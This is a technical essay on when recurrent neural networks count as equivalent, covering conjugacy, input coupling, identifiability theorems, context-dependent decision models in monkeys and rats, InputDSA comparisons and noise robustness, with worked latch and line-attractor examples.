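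Experimenters choose among these standards partly based on what they can measure. Turner and colleagues characterize a solution by its activity during the task and its responses to unexpected stimuli, because both can also be measured in animals. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* describes separate measurements of dynamics, weights and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

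### A latch with an input

The standards come apart even in a system with one variable. Consider the latch

dx/dt = x − x³ + bu,  y = x

which is one bit of the idealized three-bit memory with an input added. Without input, b has no effect, so latches with b = 0.3 and b = 1 have the same stable points at −1 and 1 and the same basin boundary at 0.

Suppose two latches follow dx/dt = x − x³ + bu, one with b = 0.3 and the other with b = 1. Both start at x = −1 and receive a constant input u = 1. The input can push the state past 0 only if b exceeds the largest value of x³ − x between −1 and 0, which is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3. With b = 0.3, the state rises only to about −0.79 and returns to −1 when the input ends. With b = 1, it crosses 0 after about 1.4 time units, settles near 1.32, and moves to 1 when the input ends, so only this latch remembers the input. A fixed-point search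 at zero input would find no difference between the two, but a search with the input on would find three fixed points for b = 0.3 and one for b = 1.

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, argue that fixed points give an incomplete account of a computation for reasons like this, and because much of the computation may happen before the state settles. They track how the state depends on the input throughout a trial. For the latch under a constant input, the sensitivity a = ∂x/∂u starts at zero and obeys

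da/dt = (1 − 3x²)a + b.

The factor in brackets is the Jacobian, which is the same for both latches at any state. The last term is the input coupling. For a small input near x = −1, the sensitivity settles at b/2, which is 0.15 for one latch and 0.5 for the other.

The latches with b = 0.8 and b = 1 can have training agreement without being input-output equivalent. Suppose training used only pulses of height 1 or −1 lasting 10 time units, and scored only the sign of the output after each pulse. Both latches would get every trial right. But a pulse of height 0.45 and the same length flips only the latch with b = 1. It adds 0.45 to that latch's velocity, which is above the threshold, but adds only 0.36 when b = 0.8, which is below it.

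Input-output equivalence does not guarantee perturbation equivalence either. Consider a network made of two copies of the b = 1 latch, where both copies receive the same input and the output is the average of their states. If the copies start in the same state, they stay in the same state, so the output always equals that of a single latch. But if both are at −1 and a disturbance pushes one to 0.5, only that copy flips to 1, and the average settles at 0. The same disturbance to a single latch would flip its output to 1.

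### One relabelling for dynamics, inputs and readout

Reversing the sign of the input coupling gives a latch with b = −1, which is conjugate to the latch with b = 1 through h(x) = −x. The conjugacy includes the input, because substituting y = −x into the equation for b = 1 gives dy/dt = y − y³ − u. If one latch starts at −1 and the other at 1, their states remain negatives of each other under every shared input. Each latch outputs its own state, so their outputs are also negatives of each other. To make the outputs agree, one has to transform the readout along with the state, so that the latch with b = −1 outputs −y.

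A definition of equivalence for input-driven networks therefore has to add a condition on the readouts, g₁ and g₂, to the one that Cotler and colleagues wrote down. Two networks with next-state maps F and G are equivalent if a single relabelling h satisfies

h(F(x, u)) = G(h(x), u) and g₁(x) = g₂(h(x))

for every state x and every input u. If the networks start at x₀ and h(x₀), the first equation keeps their states matched at every step and the second makes their outputs equal. This is also a precise form of step-by-step equivalence. As with conjugacy, how strict it is depends on which relabellings one allows.

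The same map h must match the two networks' dynamics, inputs and readouts. For example, networks P and Q each have two unconnected leaky units with equal time constants, and both receive input only at unit 1. P's output comes from unit 1 and Q's from unit 2. The identity map matches their dynamics and inputs, and swapping the units matches their dynamics and readouts. No single map matches all three, because from rest P's output responds to the input while Q's is always zero.

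A map can meet both conditions and still change the response to a disturbance of a given size. Setting y = 10x turns the b = 1 latch into dy/dt = y − y³/100 + 10u, with readout y/10. The two systems have the same input-output map, but a push of 1.5 flips the original latch, while the rescaled one only moves from −10 to −8.5 and then returns. Perturbation equivalence therefore requires a map that preserves the size of disturbances, such as an orthogonal one.

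### Invariants that include the input

In a linear network these conditions reduce to matrix algebra. Write

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

In new coordinates z = Tx, where T is any invertible matrix, the triple (A, B, C) becomes (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹). The products CAᵏB do not change, because the factors of T cancel:

(CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ(TB) = CAᵏB.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call these products Markov parameters. In discrete time, with x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t+1), CAᵏB is the output k steps after a unit pulse reaches a network at rest. The response to any other input is a sum of scaled and delayed pulse responses, so the products determine the input-output map from rest. Two networks with n units each have the same map if their products match for k = 0 to 2n − 1, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem.

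For example, let A be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, and let the output be the sum of the two units. One network feeds its input to the unit with eigenvalue 1, so a pulse of size 1 produces the output 1, 1, 1 and so on indefinitely. The other feeds its input to the unit with eigenvalue 0.5, so the same pulse produces 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The two networks have the same A, C and immediate response CB. They first differ in CAB, which is 1 for the network that retains the pulse and 0.5 for the one in which it decays.

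When the eigenvalues of A are distinct, one can split the products into contributions from each mode:

CAᵏB = Σᵢ λᵢᵏ (C rᵢ)(lᵢ B)

Here rᵢ and lᵢ are the right and left eigenvectors of mode i, scaled so that lᵢrᵢ = 1. lᵢB is how much of an input pulse enters the mode, and Crᵢ is how strongly the mode appears in the output. On a line attractor, the left eigenvector of the slow mode is the selection vector. A change of coordinates can alter the angle between the selection vector and the input vector, but not their product lᵢB, as long as the eigenvectors are transformed too.

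A description that is unchanged by every change of coordinates can still include the input. The eigenvalues of A are invariant and do not depend on B or C, but the products CAᵏB are also invariant and depend on both. For instance, near x = 1 the latch has A = −2, B = b and C = 1, so CB is 0.3 when b = 0.3 and 1 when b = 1.

### When the same outputs imply the same dynamics

A change of coordinates leaves the input-output map alone, but two networks with the same map need not be related by one. Compare the single unit dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, whose output is x₁, with a network that adds a second unit:

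dx₂/dt = x₂,  y = x₁ + x₂

When both systems start from rest, x₂ stays at exactly zero and they give the same output for every input. But one system has a stable fixed point and the other has a saddle, where even the smallest disturbance to x₂ grows until it dominates the output.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. In a controllable system, inputs can drive the state from rest to any other state. In an observable system, any two different states eventually produce different outputs. With n units, the tests are that the matrices

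R = [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] and O = [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

both have rank n, where the semicolons stack the blocks vertically. A system that passes both tests is minimal, meaning that no system with fewer variables has the same input-output map. The two-unit example fails the test for R, because no input reaches x₂.

Kalman also proved that any two minimal constant linear systems with the same input-output map are related by a constant matrix T. The proof by Dahleh and colleagues shows how to compute T. The product OR contains only blocks of the form CAᵏB, so it is the same for both systems. If R̃ is the second system's version of R and R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of R, then T = R̃R⁺. This formula gives the relabelling directly, whereas for nonlinear networks one has to search for it.

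If the coefficients change over time, the input-output map may not determine stability. The system dx/dt = −x + u with output x is stable. Setting z = e²ᵗx gives dz/dt = z + e²ᵗu with output e⁻²ᵗz, which has the same input-output map, but a nonzero z grows even when u = 0. Kalman excludes such cases by requiring the change of coordinates T and its inverse to stay bounded. The linearization of a recurrent network along a moving trajectory also has changing coefficients, so its input-output map may not determine its stability either.

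In 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about the nonlinear problem. Sussmann (1976) proved in *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* that a minimal system with a given input-output map is again unique up to isomorphism, if its equations and output are real analytic (locally equal to their Taylor series) and its solutions exist for all time. Networks of tanh units meet both requirements, but ReLU networks fail the first because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. "Minimal" also needs a more careful definition here, because *Minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* points out that a nonlinear system with the fewest variables is not always the same as one that is accessible (a nonlinear relative of controllable) and observable.

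The isomorphism is a smooth relabelling that matches dynamics, inputs and readouts, so it preserves the fixed points under each constant input and the eigenvalues at each fixed point. Two networks with exactly the same input-output map can therefore have different dynamics only if at least one of them is not minimal or doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The double latch, for example, is not minimal because its shared input can never separate the two copies.

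### Function determines form

For standard recurrent networks, the input-output map determines even the individual weights. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, consider networks such as

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu),  y = Cx,

which start at x = 0 and apply the same nonlinear function σ to each unit. If two of these networks have the same input-output map and meet the conditions below, they have the same number of units and the same weights. The only freedom left is to renumber the units and, if σ is odd like tanh, to reverse the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit. For n units this allows 2ⁿn! matrices T, or eight when n = 2, whereas a linear network allows infinitely many.

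A single unit shows why nonlinearity matters so much. Let dx/dt = σ(bu) and y = cx, so the output changes at the rate cσ(bu). If a second unit with weights b′ and c′ gives the same output for every input, then cσ(bu) = c′σ(b′u) for all u. Equating the first derivatives at u = 0 gives cb = c′b′, and equating the third derivatives gives cb³ = c′b′³, provided that neither derivative of σ is zero there. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so the weights can differ only in sign. If σ were linear, only the first equation would apply, and b = 1, c = 2 would be indistinguishable from b = 2, c = 1.

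In a larger network, the linear theory, applied to the linearization at the origin, determines T. Because the network is nonlinear, T must also satisfy σ(Tx) = Tσ(x) for every x. When σ is tanh, only matrices that permute the units and reverse signs satisfy this condition.

The theorem's conditions exclude many trained networks:

| Condition | Networks that fail it |
|---|---|
| σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0, σ″(0) = 0 and some higher derivative at 0 not zero | Networks of ReLU or logistic units |
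| No bias terms, and a starting state of zero | Networks with trained biases or a trained starting state |
| Every input weight is nonzero, and any two units have input weights of different size on at least one channel | Networks in which only some units receive input |
| (A, B) is controllable and (A, C) is observable | Large networks with low-rank connections, or with units that have no path to the output |

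The theorem also covers the common form dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu with output y = Cx, but only if W is invertible. A low-rank W falls far short of this condition. For example, if a network has 100 units, three input channels and a W of rank 2, its state starts at zero and stays in a five-dimensional subspace. An experiment that controls only the inputs therefore can't reveal the dynamics in the other 95 dimensions.

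Albertini and Sontag later relaxed some of the conditions. Their *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* allows any starting state and lets some input weights be zero, as long as every unit receives some input and no two units have the same input weights up to an overall sign. It also proves that observability is necessary within this class, because a network with two indistinguishable starting states has the same input-output map from both. Their *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* proves a similar theorem for discrete-time networks.

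ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the function of a feedforward network unchanged, so a continuum of weights can produce the same input-output map. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) report in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that some feedforward ReLU networks have symmetries beyond scaling and renumbering, while others have only those two.

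The four standards are nearly equivalent for networks that the theorem covers. Renumbering units and reversing their signs preserves all distances, so input-output equivalence guarantees both step-by-step and perturbation equivalence. A network of 100 tanh units and one of 200 also cannot be input-output equivalent if both meet the theorem's conditions, however well they have learned the same task. Comparisons of weights should allow for the same symmetries. The Kempner Institute page describes a distance between weight matrices that ignores the numbering of units, but for tanh units, a distance that ignores only the numbering would still count a sign reversal as a difference, even though it doesn't change what the network computes.

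Albertini and Sontag show that, for analytic σ with a bounded derivative, a single well-chosen input signal is enough to determine all the weights if the output is measured exactly, and that almost any random signal would do. They leave the effect of noise as an open problem. Consider again a single unit, now with σ = tanh, first with b = 1, c = 2 and then with b = 2, c = 1. At u = 0.1 the outputs change at rates of 0.1993 and 0.1974, a difference of about 1%. At u = 3 the rates are 1.99 and 1.00. Training on small inputs alone would hardly distinguish these two units, although one responds about twice as strongly to large inputs.

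## Same internal dynamics, different routing of inputs

Two networks with the same autonomous dynamics can treat the same inputs differently, like the latches with different input couplings. This matters most when a network has to use one input and ignore another, as in context-dependent evidence accumulation. In this task, two streams of noisy evidence arrive together, along with a cue indicating which stream is relevant. The subject has to add up the evidence in only that stream and choose according to the sign of the total.

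### The task and its first network model

The best-known study of this task is *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo, Shenoy and Newsome, 2013). Monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. Signals about the irrelevant feature still reached the frontal eye fields, a cortical area involved in such decisions. This was evidence against early gating, the proposal that the brain blocks irrelevant evidence before it reaches decision-making areas.

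Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the task, and its activity resembled their recordings. For each cue, the network stored the running total of the evidence on a line attractor. Each pulse of evidence pushed the state off the line, and the state then relaxed back to a new position if the pulse was relevant, or close to where it had started if it was irrelevant. Mante and colleagues concluded that the cue changed the recurrent dynamics and not the input. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, later found that this is one of three ways to solve the task, and that the monkey data are compatible with all three.

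### How much of a pulse the network keeps

Near a line attractor, the linearized dynamics are

dr/dt = Mr + i u(t)

where r is the displacement from a fixed point on the line, i is the input vector and u is the strength of the evidence. Let ρ be the vector of length 1 that points along the line, so that Mρ = 0. The selection vector s is the left eigenvector for the same mode, which means sM = 0, and its scale is set by s·ρ = 1. Multiplying the equation by s gives

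d(s·r)/dt = (s·i) u(t).

The quantity s·r therefore changes only while evidence arrives, and a unit pulse adds s·i to it. All the other modes decay, so the state ends at some point cρ on the line. Since s·(cρ) = c, the pulse changes the total c by s·i.

The selection vector usually does not point along the line, because a neural network's connections are rarely symmetric. The angle between an input and the line is therefore a poor guide to how much of the input the network keeps. In their supplement, Pagan and colleagues give examples with the input vector (1, 0.8) and different lines. The line is about 6° from the input in one example and about 84° in another, but both systems keep 0.2 of the pulse.

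To solve the task, a network must keep more of a pulse when its feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Write Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Then

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms cancel. The first term comes from a change in the input vector and the second from a change in the selection vector.

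Pagan and colleagues split the first term again, according to whether the input vector changes along the line or at right angles to it. In direct input modulation, the input vector changes along the line, so a relevant pulse immediately moves the state further along the line than an irrelevant one does. In indirect input modulation, it changes at right angles to the line, so the two pulses have the same immediate effect on the total, and their effects differ only as the state relaxes. Selection-vector modulation also acts through the relaxation, but it changes the recurrent dynamics instead of the input vector.

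Any network that solves the task with parallel line attractors in the two contexts uses one of these solutions or a mixture of them. Early gating is a special case in which the irrelevant input vector is zero, and it can be direct or indirect. In the brain, a change in the selection vector has to occur in the circuit that accumulates the evidence, but a change in the input vector could occur earlier, in a sensory area or on the pathway from it.

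### A two-variable example of each solution

The following system is a constructed illustration, not one of Pagan and colleagues' networks:

dx/dt = ay,  dy/dt = −y

Every point with y = 0 is a fixed point, so the x-axis is a line attractor. As y decays from y₀ to zero, x changes by ay₀. The selection vector is therefore (1, a), and a pulse with input vector (p, q) changes the stored total by p + aq.

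Suppose that three networks are identical in the irrelevant context, with a = 1 and i = (2, −2). An irrelevant pulse first moves x to 2, and x then decays to zero as 2e^(−t). In the relevant context, each network changes one thing:

| Solution | a | i | Total kept | x after a relevant pulse | Difference in x from an irrelevant pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | 1 | (3, −2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 + 2e^(−t) | 1 |
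| Indirect input modulation | 1 | (2, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + e^(−t) | 1 − e^(−t) |
| Selection-vector modulation | 0.5 | (2, −2) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + e^(−t) | 1 − e^(−t) |

All three networks keep 1 unit of a relevant pulse and nothing of an irrelevant one. The first two have identical autonomous dynamics in both contexts, and only their input vectors differ. The last two have the same x at every moment in both contexts and differ only in y, so an experimenter who measures only the position along the line cannot tell them apart.

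### Networks engineered to use a chosen solution

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units on a version of the task, starting from different random weights. Every network learned it, and most solutions were close to pure selection-vector modulation. The researchers then computed new input weights for trained networks to find out whether other solutions were possible.

This works because the cue moves the fixed points of a tanh network, which changes the slope of tanh at each unit. The slopes alter both the selection vector and the effective strength of each input weight. These changes make three contributions to Δ(s·i), each linear in the input weights, so one can solve for weights that keep one contribution and make the other two zero. One further condition ensures that the network ignores irrelevant pulses.

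Two networks engineered from the same trained network keep its recurrent weights and cue weights, so when there is no evidence they have exactly the same fixed points and Jacobians in each context. A fixed-point search between pulses would return identical results for both, even if one uses direct input modulation and the other uses selection-vector modulation. This follows from the construction, so it does not depend on how well any similarity measure works.

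The engineered networks performed the task well whichever solution they used. Their average trajectories all looked qualitatively like the monkey data when plotted in the same way. The resemblance between the 2013 network and the monkeys' brains was therefore weak evidence for selection-vector modulation. Training had also mostly produced solutions from one small part of the possible range, so a large collection of trained networks would have given a misleading idea of what is possible.

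Some published models can use only part of this range. Pagan and colleagues show that a network whose recurrent weight matrix has rank 1 cannot use selection-vector modulation, because its selection vector always points in the same direction, however the cue changes the slopes.

### Rats that perform the task in different ways

To see which solutions animals use, Pagan and colleagues built an auditory version of the task for rats. On each trial, a rat heard a train of short tones for 1.3 seconds, at an overall rate of 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In location blocks, the rat had to turn to the side that had played more tones. In frequency blocks, it had to turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. Because the tones came at random but known times, the researchers could estimate the effect of a single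 tone.

The study used 26 rats and recorded from 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven of them. During the tones, the activity that predicted the rat's choice moved along a nearly straight line, which the researchers call the choice axis. Its direction differed between contexts by 1.6° on average, and the difference was not significant in six of the seven rats. This supports the assumption of parallel line attractors, although a straight choice axis does not prove that the states along it are fixed points.

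The neural test measured how much farther a pulse moved activity along the choice axis when it was relevant than when it was irrelevant. This difference, shown in the last column of the table in the example above, is constant for direct input modulation and grows from zero for the other two solutions. In the engineered networks, its slope reliably indicated the share of direct input modulation. The slope varied widely between rats, and even between location and frequency in the same rat.

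The theory also predicts a difference in behaviour. When a pulse arrives just before the decision, the state has little time to relax. In the example, 0.1 time units after a pulse, the difference between relevant and irrelevant is 1 for direct input modulation but only about 0.1 for the other two solutions. A rat that relies on relaxation should therefore respond to irrelevant pulses nearly as much as to relevant ones at the end of the train, while a rat that uses direct input modulation should distinguish them equally well throughout. The choices of 18 rats varied in this respect too, although all performed the task well.

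In the seven recorded rats, the neural and behavioural slopes were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73, P < 0.01). The correlation is negative because the neural difference grows after a pulse, while the behavioural one shrinks towards the decision. The researchers used pulses from the first half of the train for the neural slope and from the second half for the behavioural one, so the same pulses cannot have produced both. But the correlation is based on 14 points, two from each rat, and for location or frequency alone it reached only P < 0.1. The researchers also recorded 2,047 neurons from one rat but 54 from another, so some neural slopes must be much less certain than others.

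These results are good evidence that rats differ in their share of direct input modulation. They do not show how the remainder divides between indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation, which can both produce the same movement along the choice axis. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a full answer requires estimating the selection vector in each context. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* studies the same problem in networks with low-rank weight matrices.

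### Whether the three solutions are equivalent

Pagan and colleagues treat the three solutions as different mechanisms. Whether they are also different dynamical systems depends on which relabellings one allows. The calculations below use the two-variable example and are not from Pagan and colleagues.

When they receive no evidence, the three networks are linearly equivalent in each context, because each has one mode with eigenvalue 0 and one with eigenvalue −1. These eigenvalues do not show how a network ignores irrelevant pulses.

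The networks remain equivalent when the input is included, as long as each context has its own relabelling. In the relevant context, the map (x, y) → (x + y/2, y) carries the dynamics of the direct network onto those of the selection-vector network, and the input vector (3, −2) onto (2, −2). The map (x, y) → (x + y/2, y/2) carries the dynamics of the direct network onto those of the indirect network, and the input vector (3, −2) onto (2, −1). In the irrelevant context, the networks are already identical. Both maps change x while y is decaying, so the outputs agree only once the state has settled.

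The networks differ if the same linear map has to work in both contexts. The cue changes the recurrent dynamics of the selection-vector network but not those of the other two, and a fixed change of coordinates cannot remove that difference. A linear map between the direct and indirect networks must leave y unchanged to preserve their common dynamics and irrelevant input, but it must halve y to match their relevant inputs, so no such map exists.

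The stricter requirement is the appropriate one if the cue can change while the network holds a total, because the state then passes from one context to the other. It also gives a test. Suppose that a relevant pulse arrives and the cue switches immediately afterwards, without itself moving the state:

| Cue during the pulse → cue afterwards | Direct or indirect input modulation | Selection-vector modulation |
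|---|---|---|
| Relevant → irrelevant | Keeps 1 | Keeps 0 |
| Irrelevant → relevant | Keeps 0 | Keeps 1 |

How much the network keeps depends on the context at the moment of the pulse with input modulation, and on the context during the relaxation with selection-vector modulation. If the context changes between the two, the settled outputs differ, so the networks are not input-output equivalent once the cue counts as an input. The rat experiment kept the context the same for at least 30 trials at a time, which rules out this comparison.

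The distinction between direct and indirect input modulation is less robust, because it depends on which directions count as perpendicular to the line. If we describe the indirect network by z = x + y and y instead of x and y, its dynamics become dz/dt = 0 and dy/dt = −y, and its selection vector becomes (1, 0), which points along the line. The cue's effect on the input vector changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Only the part along the line now contributes to the total, so the same network uses 100% direct input modulation. Any network with the same selection vector in both contexts allows a similar change of coordinates.

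Firing rates are natural coordinates for a neuroscientist, but even dividing each neuron's rate by its variability could change the percentages of direct and indirect modulation. The share of selection-vector modulation, however, does not change when the same linear map is applied in both contexts.

A nonlinear change of variables can change whether the effect of context appears in the input vector or the selection vector. In a common type of network, each unit has an activation x, which resembles the current flowing into a neuron, and a firing rate r = tanh(x). The cue moves the fixed points, so small changes around them are related by r = Dx, where the matrix of slopes D differs between contexts. Pagan and colleagues explain that linearizing in terms of activations gives an input vector i that is the same in both contexts, while linearizing in terms of firing rates gives Di, which varies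 with context. Mante and colleagues used activations, so they could only have found selection-vector modulation. When the analysis was repeated with firing rates, most trained networks were still near that solution, although other results were now possible.

The function tanh relabels the states in the same way in both contexts, and both it and its inverse are smooth. Smooth conjugacy therefore does not preserve the split between changes of input and changes of selection vector, even when the same relabelling is used in both contexts. Which of the three solution names fits a network depends on the variables chosen to describe it. There may be good biological reasons for that choice, but the dynamics do not determine it.

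### A slow manifold in place of the line attractor

The analysis so far assumes that the network has a line attractor and that pulses are brief. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) question both assumptions in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, using a 100-unit network that performs Mante and colleagues' task. They studied its spectral submanifolds, which are curved surfaces tangent to the directions of the slowest modes at a fixed point. Such a surface extends beyond the region where the linear approximation holds, and nearby trajectories converge to it. In this network, a fifth-order polynomial describing the motion along a single curve reconstructed the full network's trajectories with a normalized error of about 0.03.

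Marraffa and colleagues found that, with the evidence switched off, the network had a stable fixed point near the starting state, with one mode slower than the others. The apparent line of fixed points was a slow manifold, along which the state drifted towards this single point. With constant evidence, the same curve contained two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. Changing the evidence moved the unstable point along the curve, so that the starting state fell into the basin of the correct choice.

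On this account, the input selects the dynamics instead of pushing the state along a fixed line. Marraffa and colleagues support this with a case in which the network chose correctly even though the input vector, projected onto the curve, pointed towards the wrong choice. They conclude that the direction of the input does not determine the choice by itself. They say their analysis helps distinguish among three hypotheses about how the network selects evidence, but they do not choose one for this network.

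The wrong-way input is weaker evidence against the selection vector than it seems. If the projection was perpendicular to the curve, it measured only the immediate displacement, which relaxation can reverse. The displacement that remains after relaxation depends on the left eigenvector. The two analyses also concern different inputs. For a brief pulse, a sufficiently slow manifold behaves much like a line attractor, and s·i remains a good approximation. Evidence that stays on for a whole trial can carry the state far from the point of linearization, and then the fixed points that exist under that input matter more. A search with the evidence switched off would find none of the three fixed points that Marraffa and colleagues use to explain the choice.

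### Measuring the input coupling from recordings

All of these analyses require the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extended DSA to recordings that include the inputs, by fitting

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

where A describes the internal dynamics and B the input coupling. From these they build the controllability matrix K = [B, AB, A²B, …], whose columns are the states of the network at successive steps after a unit pulse. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖CK₁ − K₂‖² over all orthogonal matrices C. With the best C in hand, one can also compare the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately. The minimization has an exact solution, which makes it much faster than the search that DSA requires.

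Suppose we measure the two-variable networks each time y has halved and use the first two columns of K. In the relevant context, the direct and indirect networks have the same A, so comparing only their internal dynamics gives a distance of zero, while InputDSA gives about 2.3. InputDSA gives a distance of about 0.8 between the direct and selection-vector networks, although a linear map matches both their dynamics and their inputs in that context. Like DSA, InputDSA allows only rotations and reflections, so it counts some linearly equivalent networks as different.

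For their main test, Huang and colleagues generated two random A matrices and two random B matrices and combined them into four systems. Each system had 20 variables, but the analysis used only two of them. They ran each system four times with different inputs and starting states, then checked whether the distances grouped the 16 recordings correctly. They scored the grouping with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

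| Method of fitting | Grouping by A | Grouping by B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DMD, as in DSA | 0.60 | Does not estimate B |
| DMD with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMD with inputs | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The middle method fails on B because an input also reaches the 18 hidden variables, which pass it on to the visible ones later. A simple regression wrongly attributes some of this delayed effect to the input coupling. The subspace method first uses past inputs and measurements to estimate the hidden state. The scores in the table come from one random draw of the matrices, but the subspace method also separated the groups best across 100 draws.

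In the preprint of the same work, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) applied InputDSA to networks that learned by reinforcement to find the source of a simulated odour plume. Of 15 networks, they compared the five best, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with the five worst, which never succeeded. The best networks had similar input coupling, which differed from that of the worst, but the two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly. Comparing only internal dynamics would have missed the main difference between the successful and unsuccessful networks, although five networks per group is a small sample.

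They also analysed recordings from four rats that accumulated auditory evidence without a change of context. An earlier study had estimated when the rat committed to a choice on each trial. After this moment, the estimated effect of the inputs weakened and that of the internal dynamics strengthened. This agrees with the earlier study's conclusion that rats stop relying on new evidence once they have committed. Neither application compared different solutions to the context-dependent task. Doing so would require fitting A and B separately in each context, because the cue can change both.

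The method assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may poorly describe an input that multiplies activity. It also works less well when the input depends on the state, as it can when a network's actions determine what it senses next. When Mai and Clarke (2026) applied InputDSA to networks with fixed random recurrent weights in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, the subspace method became numerically unstable and gave distances above one million. They went back to the simpler regression, and using it is less of a concern in their case because they could observe every unit.

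### One response or several

Input coupling can change not only how much of a pulse a network keeps, but also whether the network's starting state has a lasting effect on its response. A network has the echo state property for a given input sequence if that input drives it to the same trajectory from any starting state. Ceni and colleagues generalize this with the echo index, which counts the stable trajectories that a network can follow under the same input. An index of 2 means that the response depends on which of two groups of states the network started in.

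Ceni and colleagues point out that some tasks require a network to have several possible responses to the same input, although researchers have often treated this loss of the echo state property as a loss of reliability. For instance, a network that adds incoming numbers modulo N needs N responses, one for each possible starting value. Ceni and colleagues also prove that a network with several attractors at rest can keep several responses under weak inputs, and that sufficiently strong inputs leave only one.

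A single unit is enough to illustrate both results:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + bu(t+1))

Without input, the unit has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96, whatever the value of b. If the input alternates between 0.4 and −0.4 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0.96 stays above 0.7 and one that starts at −0.96 stays below −0.7, so the unit has two stable responses. If b = 10, the same input drives tanh into its flat region at every step, and the distance between any two states shrinks by more than 85% each time, so both starting states lead to the same trajectory. Although the two units have identical attractors without input, only the state of the unit with b = 1 still depends on where it started when the input ends.

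## Same dynamics, different robustness to noise and perturbation

A conjugacy may stretch some distances between states and shrink others, as the map between the fast and slow leaky units does. Noise and damage act on a network's actual units, and relabelling the states does not change the size of the noise or damage. Two conjugate networks can therefore differ in how long they hold a memory and how far a small disturbance moves them.

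### A scaled double well

The noise-free latch dx/dt = x − x³ belongs to a family of systems,

dy/dt = y − y³/a²,

with stable points at −a and a and an unstable point at 0. The substitution y = ax turns the latch into any other member, so all of them are linearly equivalent. They also share their eigenvalues, −2 at the stable points and 1 at the unstable one. As in the earlier example with a = 10, rescaling the input coupling and the readout to match also keeps the input-output map the same.

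White noise of the same intensity D in every member adds a term √(2D) ξ(t) to the equation. Without noise, the state moves downhill in the potential V(y) = −y²/2 + y⁴/(4a²), which has a well at each stable point. Noise occasionally carries the state over the barrier of height V(0) − V(a) = a²/4 between the wells.

Kramers' formula gives the average time this takes. As Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, describe it, the time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, and a prefactor depends on the curvature of the potential at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. Here the curvatures are 2 and −1, so

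mean escape time ≈ (2π/√2) e^(a²/(4D)).

For D = 0.02, two members of the family compare as follows:

| | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier height | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Barrier height divided by D | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| Mean escape time | About 1.2 million | About 100 |
| Chance that the stored bit is correct after 100 time units | About 99.99% | About 57% |

The formula assumes weak noise. For a = 0.5 the barrier is only about three times D, so 100 is a rough figure, but that error cannot explain a difference of four orders of magnitude. The formula also fails where a curvature is zero, and it requires a potential, which networks with asymmetric connections generally lack. The numbers above therefore illustrate the effect of scale but do not predict escape times for a trained network.

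A short recording could easily fail to show the difference. Near a stable point, both latches fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.1 because they have the same eigenvalues there. The basin boundary is ten standard deviations from the stable point when a = 1 but only five when a = 0.5.

### Whether the noise should be relabelled too

One can object that this comparison relabels the states and leaves the noise behind. Applying y = ax to the whole noisy latch changes the noise intensity from D to a²D. For a = 0.5 this is 0.005, the barrier is again 12.5 times the noise intensity, and the escape time is again 1.2 million. A nonlinear relabelling can carry noise along too. By Itô's formula, the rule for changing variables in a noisy equation, y = h(x) obeys

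dy = [h′(x) f(x) + D h″(x)] dt + h′(x) √(2D) dW,

where dW is the random increment of the noise. The relabelled noise now depends on the state, and the term with h″ adds a drift that the noise-free system does not have.

The objection correctly shows that the latch with a = 0.5 holds its memory as well as the other if its noise is a quarter as intense. But there is no reason to expect this difference in noise if both latches are built from the same components, or from neurons that are all about equally variable. With equal noise, the latch with a = 0.5 is much worse at holding its memory.

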